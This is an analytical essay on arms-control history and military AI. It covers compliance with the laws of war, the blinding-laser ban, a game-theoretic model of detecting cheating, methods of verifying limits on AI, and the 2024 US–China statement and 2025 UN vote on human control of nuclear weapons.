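Legro did not conclude that norms are irrelevant, and his test is limited to three norms and a few countries in one war. It also measures specificity together with age and acceptance, so it does not isolate clarity. A rule can score well on specificity despite having many conditions, as the submarine protocol did. If Legro had rated the rules only on having no exceptions, as Schelling's theory suggests, the rule against gas would have ranked first.

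Culture is also difficult to separate from circumstances. Germany had a small surface fleet and an enemy that depended on imports by sea, so its navy had good reason to develop a culture of raiding merchant ships. Morrow disputes Legro's account of culture, including on bombing, and the Luftwaffe did show little reluctance to bomb Warsaw or Rotterdam. Even so, Legro's evidence suggests that good wording is unlikely to save a limit that an armed service regards as an obstacle to its main task.

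### Breaches by governments and breaches by soldiers

Three cases from one war are limited evidence. *Compliance with the Laws of War* (Morrow and Jo, 2006) describes a much larger body of evidence, covering wars between states from the Boxer Rebellion, which began in 1899, to the Gulf War of 1991. Morrow and Hyeran Jo divided each war into pairs of enemies and judged how each side behaved toward the other in nine areas, including the treatment of prisoners and civilians and the use of chemical weapons.

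For each area they scored the gravity and the frequency of a side's breaches from one to four and multiplied the two scores. They then grouped the results into four levels, from full compliance to noncompliance. They separately scored whether the government had ordered the breaches, how clearly illegal the breaches were, and how good the evidence was. In *The Laws of War as an International Institution* (2009), Morrow's earlier draft of the book, 41 per cent of the 947 cases with usable evidence showed full compliance, 32 per cent high compliance, 21 per cent low compliance and 6 per cent noncompliance.

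Compliance depended more on the subject of the rule than on anything else Morrow measured, although the other side's conduct mattered almost as much when both sides had ratified the treaty. The table ranks eight of the nine subjects from best kept to worst. Morrow left out the ninth, declarations of war, because a state can break that rule only once, at the start of a war.

| Area, from best kept to worst | Who is typically in a position to break the rule |
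|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | The high command, which must issue the weapons |
| Armistices and ceasefires | Local commanders |
| Conduct on the high seas | Ship captains |
| Aerial bombing | Aircrew |
| Cultural property | Individual soldiers |
| Treatment of the wounded | Individual soldiers |
| Prisoners of war | Individual soldiers |
| Treatment of civilians | Individual soldiers |

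Morrow explains the order by who can commit a breach. A soldier cannot use gas unless commanders hand it out, but any soldier with a rifle can shoot a prisoner. When soldiers kill prisoners, the enemy cannot easily tell whether their government ordered it or a few men lost control. If the enemy retaliates for what was really indiscipline, it can provoke more retaliation, and the rule can collapse without either government deciding to abandon it.

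A government's rule that software must never order a nuclear strike resembles the gas rule, because only senior leaders could give software that authority. A rule that operators must properly examine every drone target is more like the rules on prisoners, because thousands of tired people could break it on any day of a war, whatever their government intended.

The ranking does not track clarity closely. States complied better on aerial bombing, where no treaty ever came into force, than on the treatment of prisoners, which detailed conventions govern. Gas is at the top of the list, but some of that good record must come from states that had no gas and did not want any. Morrow and Jo assumed that every state could have produced chemical weapons, and they recorded full compliance wherever the specialist histories mentioned no use.

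Reciprocity was strong. In more than 90 per cent of the cases, the two enemies were within one level of each other. Morrow estimated that once one side had committed a breach, the chance that the other would do so was over 40 per cent within a day and about 83 per cent within five days. The timing suggests that many of these second breaches were reprisals, though it does not prove it. Sides very rarely showed restraint when their enemy committed frequent, serious breaches, and those that did usually had little means of replying.

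Reciprocity was stronger when both sides had ratified the relevant treaty. *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?* (Morrow 2007) also found that democracies were more likely to comply with a treaty if they had ratified it, while ratification made no difference to how other governments behaved.

Morrow's draft is inconsistent about whether clarity matters. He first reports that states responded about as strongly to legally doubtful breaches as to clear ones, except when the two sides had not both ratified the treaty. Later he writes that they responded more strongly to clear breaches, which he treats as support for bright lines. The data could hardly settle this, because only ten cases involved legally disputed breaches between states that had both ratified. The summary published with Morrow and Jo's data, *Replication data for: Compliance with the Laws of War*, is more favourable to bright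 lines, stating that treaties strengthen reciprocity by clarifying what counts as a breach.

The German army treated two groups of prisoners very differently under the same rule. Germany had ratified the 1929 convention on prisoners, and about 4 per cent of its Western prisoners died in its camps, against 57 per cent of its Soviet prisoners. The law professor Adam Chilton cites these figures in *Gaming the Laws of War*, a review of Morrow's book. Morrow argues that the rates differed because the Western powers had also ratified the convention and the Soviet Union had not. Nazi racial policy must also account for much of the gap. Germany knew what the convention required, but the clear text did not protect the Soviet prisoners.

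Chilton admires the study but finds it hard to follow how Morrow tested each hypothesis. He also questions how well the findings will apply to later conflicts. Nearly every state has now ratified the main conventions, so ratification no longer indicates which states intend to comply. Morrow's theory implies that treaties work partly by revealing which governments were already willing to accept a limit. If so, pressing a reluctant rival to sign would make its signature less informative.

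### The ban on blinding lasers

In 1995 the states party to the CCW, the consensus-based treaty forum in Geneva that later took up autonomous weapons, agreed to prohibit lasers designed to blind people permanently, before any army had fielded them widely. Scharre and Lamberth regard the ban as a notable success and credit its clear focal point and narrow scope. Armies may still use "dazzlers", lasers that blind people temporarily and serve much of the same purpose.

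There was some demand for blinding lasers before governments banned them. In 1995 a Chinese state company offered for sale a portable laser that could damage eyes at long range, and the United States was developing a rifle-mounted laser to use against enemy optics that could also blind people. The Pentagon cancelled its weapon in the same month that governments adopted the ban. But neither army's plans depended on these weapons. A soldier who can aim a laser at an enemy's face can usually shoot him instead, and lasers need a clear line of sight and work poorly in smoke or fog.

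The ban is also less clear than the slogan "no blinding lasers" suggests. It covers lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness, but not lasers that blind someone by accident while serving another purpose, such as jamming a gunsight. Two lasers could cause the same eye injury and only one would be illegal. The legal test is closer to a judgement about the designer's intent than to a bright line, and a rival cannot observe that intent on the battlefield.

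The ban on blinding lasers therefore seems to have held mainly because armies had little demand for them, though its clarity seems to have helped. Clear wording may have made the treaty easier to agree on and helped engineers see which projects to avoid, but the ban has not been tested against an army that believed it needed blinding lasers to win.

### Is clarity a cause of success or a result of low value?

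Low military value produces both clear bans and good compliance, as the blinding-laser ban illustrates. When no army needs a weapon, diplomats can easily agree to ban it outright. When armies do need it, each delegation asks for exceptions, and the text either fills with conditions, as the submarine rules did, or stays too vague for anyone to object to, as the law on bombing did. Simply counting which bans held across the whole record would therefore overstate the effect of clarity.

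Scharre and Lamberth suggest that complete bans on submarines or military aircraft might have succeeded where the partial rules failed. This seems doubtful. Britain proposed abolishing submarines between the wars, but France refused because it wanted them. The more complicated submarine rule later broke down for the same reason.

The most useful evidence would come from simple, complete bans on weapons that armies badly wanted, but there are few. The ban on using gas in Europe comes closest, and it held while both sides could retaliate. The 1972 treaty banning biological weapons was about as simple, but the Soviet Union signed it and then secretly ran a huge weapons programme that other states could not reliably detect. This evidence suggests that a clear line helps mainly when rivals can detect and respond to each other's breaches.

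Vague limits on bombing do seem to have caused harm. In 1940 each government could describe its latest step as lawful or as retaliation, and there was no obvious place to stop. A clearer rule might have slowed the process, though crews could hardly have obeyed it with the bombers of the time.

The value of a weapon also changes. In 1899 governments at The Hague banned the dropping of explosives from balloons for five years. The rule was clear, and governments gave up little by accepting it, because balloons were hard to steer and few armies could have made much use of them. When the ban came up for renewal in 1907, airships and aeroplanes were beginning to fly, and Germany, France, Russia and Japan did not sign. Rivals that give up little by accepting a limit on military AI today could likewise abandon it once the technology becomes more useful, and AI is improving much faster than aircraft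 did.

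## Can a rival tell whether a limit on AI is being kept?

The ban on gas held where armies could see a breach and retaliate. But soldiers may never learn that the enemy has begun letting software choose its targets, because the drones look much the same as before.

### Software leaves few outward signs

A small attack drone typically carries a camera that shows a human pilot the view, a radio that lets the pilot steer, and a processor that keeps the aircraft level. Software that finds vehicles and steers the drone into them can run on the same parts, or on a slightly better processor inside the same shell. Scharre and Lamberth point out that a "smart" missile may look the same as a "dumb" one. An outsider may see a drone's sensors, but not the algorithm that interprets their data.

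The ethicist Wendell Wallach supports a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, yet concedes in *Toward a Ban on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* that the only difference between a lethal robot and a non-lethal one may be a few lines of code or a switch. An army could remove the code before an inspection and restore it afterwards. It could also update a whole fleet far faster than it could build new missiles, so a country that had kept a limit for years could abandon it overnight.

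Wallach contrasts autonomy with landmines and blinding lasers, whose use investigators can prove afterward. Engineers can add autonomy to almost any weapon, and an army that used it would probably hide the fact. The contrast works better for mines than for lasers, because investigators can dig up a mine, while the laser ban depends on what the designer intended, which is harder to prove.

### Possession, deployment and use

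A rival could look for evidence that a state possesses, deploys or uses autonomy. A state possesses autonomy once it has software that can select and attack targets. It deploys autonomy when it installs that software in its units' weapons and allows the units to switch it on. It uses autonomy when a weapon attacks something that no person selected.

Contracts, test flights, sales brochures and defectors can reveal that a state has weapons that could act alone. But this proves little about how the state uses them, since the US military already has such weapons and keeps a human in charge of them as a matter of policy. Deployment is harder to establish, because satellite images can show how many large drones are on an airfield but not which software they carry or how their crews have set it.

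When a military uses an AI weapon, the other side at least experiences the effects directly. Troops who jam a drone's radio and see it keep coming can infer that it is guiding itself. But they can't tell whether a pilot picked the target before the link failed. If one did, the drone was not autonomous under the Pentagon's definition.

The effects of a strike may reveal little about the role AI played in it. On 28 February 2026, an American Tomahawk missile destroyed an elementary school in Minab, Iran, and Iranian authorities counted 168 dead. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera et al., 2026) cites a *Military Times* investigation into the likely cause. The investigation found that Maven, an AI-driven intelligence platform used by the Pentagon, had processed old data that still listed the school as a military compound. The ruins could show what hit the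 school, but not how software contributed to the choice of target.

Evidence of use also comes late. An army can survive learning about a new kind of drone attack from the attack itself, but a state would want to know that software can order a nuclear strike before one happens.

### How much detection a limit needs

Detection does not have to be perfect. The example below uses invented numbers to show how much detection is enough. Two states, A and B, have agreed not to use AI in a certain way. In each cell of the table, the first number is A's gain for the round and the second is B's.

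| | B holds back | B cheats |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A cheats** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

In a single round, each state does better by cheating, whatever the other does, so only the prospect of losing more in later rounds can keep them honest. Suppose that after any alarm, true or false, both states abandon the limit for good and gain 1 each in every later round. The chance of an alarm in a given round is *d* if one state cheats and *f* if both are honest, since honest conduct can be mistaken for cheating. Each state values the next round at δ times the present one, with δ slightly below 1.

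Let P be the value of a future without the limit, and V the value of a future that starts with the limit in place and both states honest.

P = 1 + δP

V = 3 + δ[(1 − f)V + fP]

The square bracket covers the two ways an honest round can end, either with the limit intact or with a false alarm. Subtracting P from V gives G, the value of keeping the limit in force.

G = 2 + δ(1 − f)G, so G = 2 / [1 − δ(1 − f)]

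A state that cheats for one round immediately gains 2, because it gets 5 instead of 3. Cheating also raises the chance of losing the limit from *f* to *d*, which is an expected loss of δ(d − f)G. The state does at least as well by keeping the limit if this loss is at least 2.

δ(d − f)G ≥ 2

Substituting for G and rearranging gives the condition for restraint.

δ(1 + d − 2f) ≥ 1

A state that cannot profit from cheating for one round cannot profit from cheating for several, since it faces the same choice each time.

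Let δ be 0.9. Under a clear line, the rival might catch 60 per cent of cheating and raise a false alarm in 2 per cent of honest rounds. The left side of the condition is 0.9 × 1.56, or about 1.40, so restraint holds easily. A cheater gains 2 and loses about 8.8. Under a vague standard, the rival might catch 30 per cent of cheating and raise a false alarm in 15 per cent of honest rounds. The left side is 0.9 × 1.00, or 0.90, so restraint fails. A cheater still gains 2 but loses only about 1.1.

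In the formula, false alarms weaken the limit in two ways. Honesty protects a state less well from punishment, and the limit is less worth protecting because it will probably collapse soon. Two honest states would keep the clear line for 50 rounds on average before a false alarm ended it, but the vague standard for fewer than seven. To sustain the limit, a rival would have to catch about 15 per cent of cheating under the clear line, where the false-alarm rate is 2 per cent, and about 41 per cent under the vague standard, where it is 15 per cent.

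The numbers for the vague standard are guesses, but there is reason to expect it to produce more false alarms. Two honest observers with the complete log of the drone strike on the lorry could not agree on whether the operator had meaningful control. A hostile government with a fragment of that log would often see a breach in what the other side considered ordinary conduct. Better intelligence would not remove this kind of error, because the disagreement is about what the rule means.

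The example's assumption that one alarm ends the agreement is harsh, because real governments can ask for an explanation first. In 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union set up a standing commission to discuss such suspicions in private. A milder response makes false alarms less damaging, but it also reduces the penalty for cheating. The clear line also passes the test only because violations in the example have a good chance of being detected, which simple wording does not guarantee.

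### Inspection can reveal too much

A state could help its rival detect a breach by letting inspectors in. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, explain why states seldom do. In their model, one state can arm in secret and another wants to be sure that it has not. Inspection must reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting state would rather use what it has learned to attack or build up its own forces than keep the deal. If reassuring one side takes more openness than the other can safely allow, no agreement is possible.

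In Coe and Vaynman's account, the obstacle to a deal is that inspection can give away a military advantage, rather than the distrust between rivals that is often blamed. They show that if inspection gave away no advantage, the two sides could always find a deal, however tempting it was to cheat, because inspectors could look closely enough to catch any breach.

Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but it kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections. According to Coe and Vaynman, it feared that the United States would use the results to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections therefore never reassured Washington, and that failure contributed to the invasion of 2003. The case was a false alarm, in the terms of the example above. Coe and Vaynman's own model leaves out false alarms, since it assumes that monitoring can miss an offence but never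 detects one that did not happen.

Between the world wars, France wanted inspections to back any general limit on arms, while Britain resisted because inspectors would discover its weaknesses. The most successful agreement of the period covered only large warships, which spies could count without permission. Most Cold War agreements likewise covered weapons that each superpower could monitor by itself. The problem is not rare, since Coe and Vaynman estimate that the arms races they studied account for almost 40 per cent of all the world's arming over two centuries.

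They also argue that a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a limit of zero, because a few hidden weapons matter much more when the other side has none. This complicates the case for total bans. Schelling's reasoning favours "none" because everyone can identify it. A single sighting would prove a breach of a total ban, but somebody has to see the weapon, and a state may gain a great deal by hiding one.

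Military AI probably presents this trade-off in a severe form. An inspector who could read a drone's targeting software well enough to confirm that it waits for a human would also learn what it recognises as a tank, and so how to disguise one. *Dual Use Deception*, an article in the journal *International Organization*, separates two properties of a technology, and object-recognition software has both. Inspectors have to look more closely when the military and civilian versions are hard to tell apart, and a close look reveals many things outside the deal when armed forces use the technology throughout their work.

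Nearly 40 per cent of the 128 arms control agreements from 1817 to 2021 that Wan and colleagues examined had no form of oversight. States made 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. New START, which capped American and Russian nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor. Wan and colleagues regard agreements without oversight as fragile. Some are, but Coe and Vaynman's warship example suggests that others lack inspectors because the parties could already see whether the limits were being kept.

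### Why states wait

Secrecy also affects when states try to agree. A limit should be easiest to accept before anyone has built the weapon, yet arms control mostly deals with weapons that at least one side already has. The political scientist Justin Canfil (2019) offers an explanation in *Controlling Tomorrow*. A state with a lead in some technology keeps its work secret so that others cannot copy it, and its rivals do the same. Canfil argues that this secrecy also prevents the leader from seeing how quickly the others are catching up, so it sees no reason to give up an advantage it expects to keep. By the time it learns that the advantage is nearly gone, the technology is usually emerging or already in service.

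A state that leads in a technology would want an early limit only if it were unusually far-sighted and had reason to suspect that its lead would be short. Canfil supports the argument with a formal model, data on early agreements since 1850, and the histories of weather weapons and systems for launching weapons from the deep sea. He returned to the subject in *The Opacity Trap* (2026), an article on why states wait to govern emerging technologies. Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, cites that article for the related point that states want to keep their options open while still adopting a technology.

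Perry World House is less pessimistic about AI. Armed forces absorb new technology slowly, so an agreement made now would cover capabilities that remain unsettled for years. Private companies also develop much of the technology, and their standards and testing practices are partly public, which makes them easier to cite in an agreement than a classified programme. That helps negotiators describe a limit but gives them little information about which software a rival has put into its drones.

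### What the available methods can show

Inspectors solved a similar problem in the 1980s. The treaty that eliminated intermediate-range missiles banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons their warheads gave off, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026). Fujimoto and Benz, who work at an American national laboratory, see no equivalent for AI. Researchers can study a neural network's internal workings, but the results are not yet conclusive enough for experts on both sides to accept.

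States could instead restrict hardware, regardless of its software. Scharre and Lamberth suggest that governments worried about swarms of small anti-personnel drones could prohibit all small armed drones, whether autonomous or not. Several Cold War treaties similarly limited whole classes of missile because nobody could check which ones carried nuclear warheads. A breach would be easier to observe under this wider rule, since any armed drone below the stated size would be evidence of one. But armies would also lose their piloted drones, and few armies that have watched recent wars would agree to that.

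Two states could agree to milder limits, such as keeping armed drones out of a border strip or capping the number of launchers. Satellites can check this for large systems, but small drones can be hidden in a van. Under a cap, the other side still can't tell what software the permitted drones are running, but it needs less certainty because the cap reduces the benefit of cheating. States could also agree on rules for visible behaviour, such as how close an unmanned warship may come to other ships. Captains could report violations at once, but a software update could change the behaviour the next day.

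Wreckage can show what a weapon was able to do. A drone with no receiver for commands must have guided itself, at least at the end. If its memory survives, engineers may recover the targeting software, but an army can encrypt the memory or have the drone erase it. More often, a drone has both a radio and a capable processor, and the remains cannot show whether a human operator or the software chose the target. The country that collects the wreckage is usually the one making the accusation, so outsiders have reason to doubt its report.

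Retained logs would record whether and when somebody approved the target. A state could keep them secret and send its rival only a fingerprint of each day's log, a short code calculated from the file that would no longer match if anyone altered the file. In a dispute, it could open a single day's log and prove that nobody had changed it since sending the fingerprint. But the fingerprint would not reveal whether the log was false from the start or left out a second firing mode. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) addresses omissions in data centres by fingerprinting the traffic on the link between a whole cluster of computers and the outside world. A drone over a battlefield has no such fixed point where both sides could install a recorder.

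Most of the recent technical research concerns large computing facilities. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check how a state uses these facilities. Three rely on equipment: security features inside the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure quantities such as electrical power. The other three are whistleblowing, interviews with staff and ordinary espionage. States could use these three fairly soon, but engineers have yet to build or properly test much of the equipment.

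These methods apply to thousands of advanced chips running for months. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that much smaller systems may often be enough for narrow military purposes, and a drone's targeting software is probably one such system. Small projects also have fewer potential whistleblowers. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to track AI chips, leaves out consumer graphics chips and ordinary processors. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) treats autonomous weapons as a separate subject for regulation. The research is more relevant to large models that help commanders plan operations, if those models run in data centres that a rival can locate.

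Some checks on such centres are already practical. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) discusses inspection by video and a way to locate chips by timing their replies to servers in known places. Because no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply shows that the chip is near the server, but not what it is doing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates visits by inspectors as feasible now, though labour-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) concludes that, with enough preparation, verifying limits on large-scale AI development need be no harder than the nuclear problems that states have managed before. That preparation includes developing ways to inspect hardware without exposing its owner's secrets, the difficulty that Coe and Vaynman identified.

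### A limit that nobody can check

In 2024, American and Chinese leaders endorsed the rule that no AI decides on nuclear use. The rule is about as conspicuous as a limit on AI can be, but compliance with it is almost impossible to observe. Scharre and Lamberth think an adversary would probably be unable to see restrictions on AI in nuclear command and control, the people, procedures and equipment through which a country decides on and orders a nuclear strike. No government will let a rival examine that system, since knowing how it works would help the rival disable it. If *d* is zero, the condition for restraint in the example can never hold, however patient the two states are.

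But the example applies only if a state gains by cheating. A leader who lets software order a nuclear strike gives up the chance to stop a mistaken one. In September 1983, Soviet satellites and computers reported five American missiles on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged the report to be a false alarm. Sunlight reflected from clouds had triggered it. A government that removed human judgement from the decision would expose its own population to errors of this kind, whether or not its rival did the same.

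Suppose, then, that a state that cheats while the other holds back gains 2 instead of 5. Holding back, worth 3, is now the better choice against a rival that also holds back, so neither has to monitor the other. A state may still cheat out of fear that its rival will, because holding back alone gets it 0. With these numbers, it will hold back only if it thinks its rival is at least 50% likely to do the same. A public statement can help if the rival believes it, because a state that expects the other to hold back does better by holding back too. But the rival may not believe it, since a state that meant to cheat would also gain from persuading its rival to hold back.

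Automating the decision may be a bad idea even if the rival has done it, in which case each state will refrain with or without an agreement. Coe and Vaynman set aside the equivalent case in their model because a state that would not arm anyway needs no deal. Perry World House observes that governments have found the idea of an algorithm launching nuclear weapons by itself "relatively easy to disavow", though they have made no formal commitment to renounce it. This ease suggests they think they are giving up very little.

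A limit that rests on self-interest lasts only as long as that interest does. A government that came to fear a surprise attack on its leaders might decide that automatic retaliation was worth the risk of error. Its rival would probably not detect the change, and both countries could go on repeating the same statement. The absence of known breaches is therefore weak evidence that both sides are keeping the limit.

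The two governments have less self-interest in honoring the broader promise that Bessent described in November 2026, to keep humans involved in major military action. In a conventional war, the side that decides faster may win the battle, so a government could well gain by cheating. A week after Bessent described the understanding, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that neither government had explained how it would work.

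## What did the United States and China agree about nuclear weapons in 2024?

On 16 November 2024, two months before leaving office, President Biden met President Xi in Lima, Peru, during a summit of Pacific economies. Each government published its own summary of the meeting, called a readout, which the other did not sign. The whole commitment was a single sentence. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), Biden and Xi "affirmed the need" to keep "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons".

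The Chinese readout, *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, uses "stressed" instead of "affirmed", but the rest of the commitment is identical. Less than four hours later, the ministry published a longer account by its spokesperson, *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), which uses "affirmed".

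| | American readout | Chinese readout | Chinese overview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verb before "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | affirmed | stressed | affirmed |
| Wording on military AI in general | "in a prudent and responsible manner" | none | "a prudent and responsible attitude" |

The two verbs differ too little to matter, and the close match in wording suggests that officials had agreed on the text before the meeting. The first Chinese readout had no sentence on military AI in general, which might have looked like an objection, but the overview released the same day included one.

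At the same meeting, Biden and Xi endorsed a narrow limit on nuclear weapons and a general standard of developing military AI prudently and responsibly. Any army could claim to meet the general standard. When the UN General Assembly took up the subject a year later, it quoted the nuclear commitment but not the general standard.

### What the sentence leaves out

The Lima statement is not a treaty. The two governments did not define its terms, set up any means of checking compliance or arrange a way to raise complaints. They also affirmed only the need for human control, which is weaker than promising to maintain it. The statement uses the same term, "human control", as the general standard, and is narrower only because it applies that term to a single decision.

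The sentence does not mention AI, although it appears in a paragraph about AI in both readouts. Read literally, it would also rule out a simple automatic trigger without AI. This is probably an advantage, since the two sides did not have to agree on what counts as AI.

Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told reporters in Lima that the statement was the first of its kind by the two countries (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting*, 2024). Asked how imminent the threat was, he said he did not believe anyone was about to hand control of nuclear weapons to AI. He was more concerned about the long-term risk that two nuclear powers with advanced AI would be unable to agree on almost anything in either field. He said human control over nuclear use was a straightforward place to start.

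Sullivan was therefore not claiming to have stopped a dangerous project. He hoped that agreement on an easy point would make harder ones possible.

### From the sensor to the launch

A government responding to a nuclear attack goes through roughly seven steps. The details vary by country, and the table below follows the American procedure, which is the best known. The last column shows whether the words "decision to use" cover each step.

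| Step | What happens | Covered by the Lima wording? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Sensors | Satellites detect the heat of rocket engines, and radars later track the missiles | No |
| 2. Warning assessment | Officers judge whether the signals mean an attack, a test or a fault | No |
| 3. Options | Planners prepare the strikes from which the leader can choose | No |
| 4. Advice | Commanders and officials brief the leader and may recommend a response | No |
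| 5. Order | The leader decides whether to use nuclear weapons | Yes |
| 6. Transmission | Staff confirm that the order is genuine and send it to the forces | Unclear |
| 7. Launch | Crews in silos, submarines and aircraft carry out the order | Unclear |

It is unclear whether the statement covers the last two steps, because software that only relays a leader's order doesn't decide anything. If the software could send a launch order that no leader had given, it would be making the decision, which the statement rules out. A government could replace its launch crews with machines and still say that a human had made the decision, but it would lose the people who might notice a forged order.

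Even the fifth step has hard cases. Suppose a leader who fears a surprise attack switches on a system that will retaliate by itself if the capital is destroyed. That government could say that a human decided in advance to retaliate, while its rival could say that the machine would make the decision. Defenders and critics of the Harpy drone disagree in much the same way. By most accounts, the Soviet Union considered such a fully automatic system in the 1980s but instead built Perimeter, which left the last step to a few officers in a bunker.

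A leader might also decide to use nuclear weapons but let software choose how many to use and against which targets. Whether humans would then control "the decision to use" them depends on whether that decision includes the number and the targets. These cases are rarer and stranger than the disputes over meaningful human control in an ordinary drone strike, so the Lima line is still much clearer than a requirement for meaningful human control.

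### A false warning with a human in charge

The first four steps can largely determine the fifth. An invented example shows how, and it begins with some arithmetic about false alarms.

Suppose a warning system detects 99 per cent of real attacks and raises a false alarm on one day in 10,000, or about once in 27 years. On a quiet day, the chance of a real attack might be one in 100,000. If the alarm sounds on such a day, the probability that the attack is real is approximately

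(0.99 × 0.00001) / (0.99 × 0.00001 + 0.0001) ≈ 0.09

So even this very good system's alarms would be false about ten times out of eleven. In a severe crisis, when the chance of an attack on a given day might be one in 1,000, the same alarm would be right about 91 per cent of the time. How far the alarm can be trusted depends heavily on how likely an attack seemed before it sounded, and somebody has to estimate that from intelligence and politics.

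Now suppose an AI system makes the estimate. Two navies have clashed, and one country's system combines satellite data with reports on enemy forces. Its developers trained it mostly on simulations, because nobody has data from a real nuclear attack. The enemy has sent its submarines to sea to protect them, but the system treats this as preparation for a first strike. It puts the chance of a first strike that day at one in 1,000, when the true figure is closer to one in 100,000.

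A satellite then mistakes a large fire for missile launches. The president's screen shows a 91 per cent probability of attack and three possible responses, two of which will expire in six minutes. The general briefing the president has seen only that screen. The president asks how sure they are, the general repeats the figure, and the president orders a strike.

In this example, a human makes the decision, so nobody breaches the Lima statement. But the president sees only a single number. In 1983, Stanislav Petrov could see that the warning showed only five missiles, which seemed to him a strange way to start a nuclear war. The president has no such detail to question.

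*Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*, an analysis from RSIS, a research school in Singapore, describes the weaknesses behind this example. Developers have little data for training and testing such systems, so good results in simulations may not carry over to a real crisis. A model's recommendation can also seem more objective than a person's, which may lead operators to rely on it too much under pressure.

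AI might also prevent the mistake. If better software cut false alarms to a tenth of the assumed rate, an alarm on a quiet day would be correct about half the time instead of 9 per cent. Faster analysis could give the leader more time to think. So it is not obvious that governments should keep AI out of the early steps. But a government could hardly measure such an improvement before relying on it, because the false alarms that matter come decades apart and the system has to recognise an event that has never happened.

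### Wordings that reach further

The United States, Britain and France had already made a broader commitment in 2022, in a joint paper for a conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. They repeated it in October 2025 in France's *Explanation of vote* (2025), a statement to a UN committee on behalf of all three. The commitment is to keep "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" their decisions on nuclear use.

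"Informing" extends the commitment back to sensors, warnings, options and advice, and "executing" extends it forward to transmission and launch. In the example, an officer would have had to take some part in assessing the warning, but the general who read out the 91 per cent figure was arguably involved. Each government can also decide which actions are "critical". The wording covers far more of the danger than the Lima statement does, but a rival would find it much harder to say when somebody had broken it.

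Three weeks before the Lima statement, the Biden administration applied nearly the same rule to its own agencies. *Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security* (Liang, 2024) reports that a framework published on 24 October 2024 prohibited agencies from using AI to remove a human "in the loop" from actions critical to informing and executing the president's decisions "to initiate or terminate" nuclear use. The Lima statement does not mention decisions to terminate use. Agencies could seek annual waivers from some of the framework's other requirements, but not from this prohibition.

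The framework was an executive policy, which a later president could replace. In December 2024, Congress added a law, through the annual defence authorisation act, making it US policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the requirement for "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The provision also mentions checking orders from command authorities. It therefore deals mainly with the steps after the president's decision, and does much less to guard against a misleading warning before it.

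The provision is a statement of policy with no penalty. In 2023, Senator Edward Markey, Representative Ted Lieu and others introduced a stricter bill. It would have denied federal money to any autonomous system that could launch a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control, but Congress did not pass it.

American policy already went further than the sentence Biden and Xi endorsed in Lima, so the United States gave up nothing new by agreeing to it. When reporters asked why China had accepted the sentence, Sullivan declined to speak for Beijing.

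### The vote at the United Nations

In 2025, Mexico led an attempt to extend human control to all of nuclear command and control. The General Assembly adopted the resulting text, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), on 1 December as resolution 80/23, which is not legally binding.

In the resolution, the Assembly demanded that humans keep control and oversight of nuclear command systems, with or without AI, until states have eliminated nuclear weapons. It also urged nuclear-weapon states to publish policies stating that systems with AI "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". Such a policy is close to a bright line, while the demand for human control and oversight is a general standard. The Assembly took note of the Lima statement and urged other states to make similar declarations.

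The vote was 118 in favour and 9 against, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. None of the nine nuclear-armed states voted in favour, and six of them voted against, along with Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic.

The table summarises the nuclear-armed states' explanations. Russia gave its reasons before the committee vote, in UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025), and India gave its afterwards, in UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025). The entries for China and Pakistan are based on RSIS.

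| State | Vote | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| United States, Britain, France | Against | The text gave too little weight to the possible benefits of AI |
| Russia | Against | The text was premature, and nuclear powers should discuss the subject first, as part of wider strategic questions |
| Israel, North Korea | Against | Both spoke before the committee vote, but only about other resolutions |
| China | Abstained | Its reasons were similar to those of the other nuclear powers |
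| India | Abstained | Humans would make decisions on nuclear use, but the subject needed more discussion and AI might improve these systems |
| Pakistan | Abstained | The text omitted other risks where AI and nuclear weapons meet, and ignored differences in how states run these systems and what they disclose |

Russia also objected that states had no shared understanding of "artificial intelligence" or "human control", so they could interpret any commitment differently. This is a fair criticism of the Assembly's main demand, though it would also be a convenient argument for a government that wanted no limit at all. India, too, said that states understood some of the concepts differently.

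India's position on who should decide to use nuclear weapons is almost the same as the Lima statement's. The United States, China, Britain and France had also affirmed that humans would keep control of decisions on nuclear use. So at least five nuclear-armed states accept this narrow principle, but none of them voted for a resolution that combined it with broader demands. This is consistent with the idea that rivals find a rule about the final decision easier to accept than a standard for the whole system.

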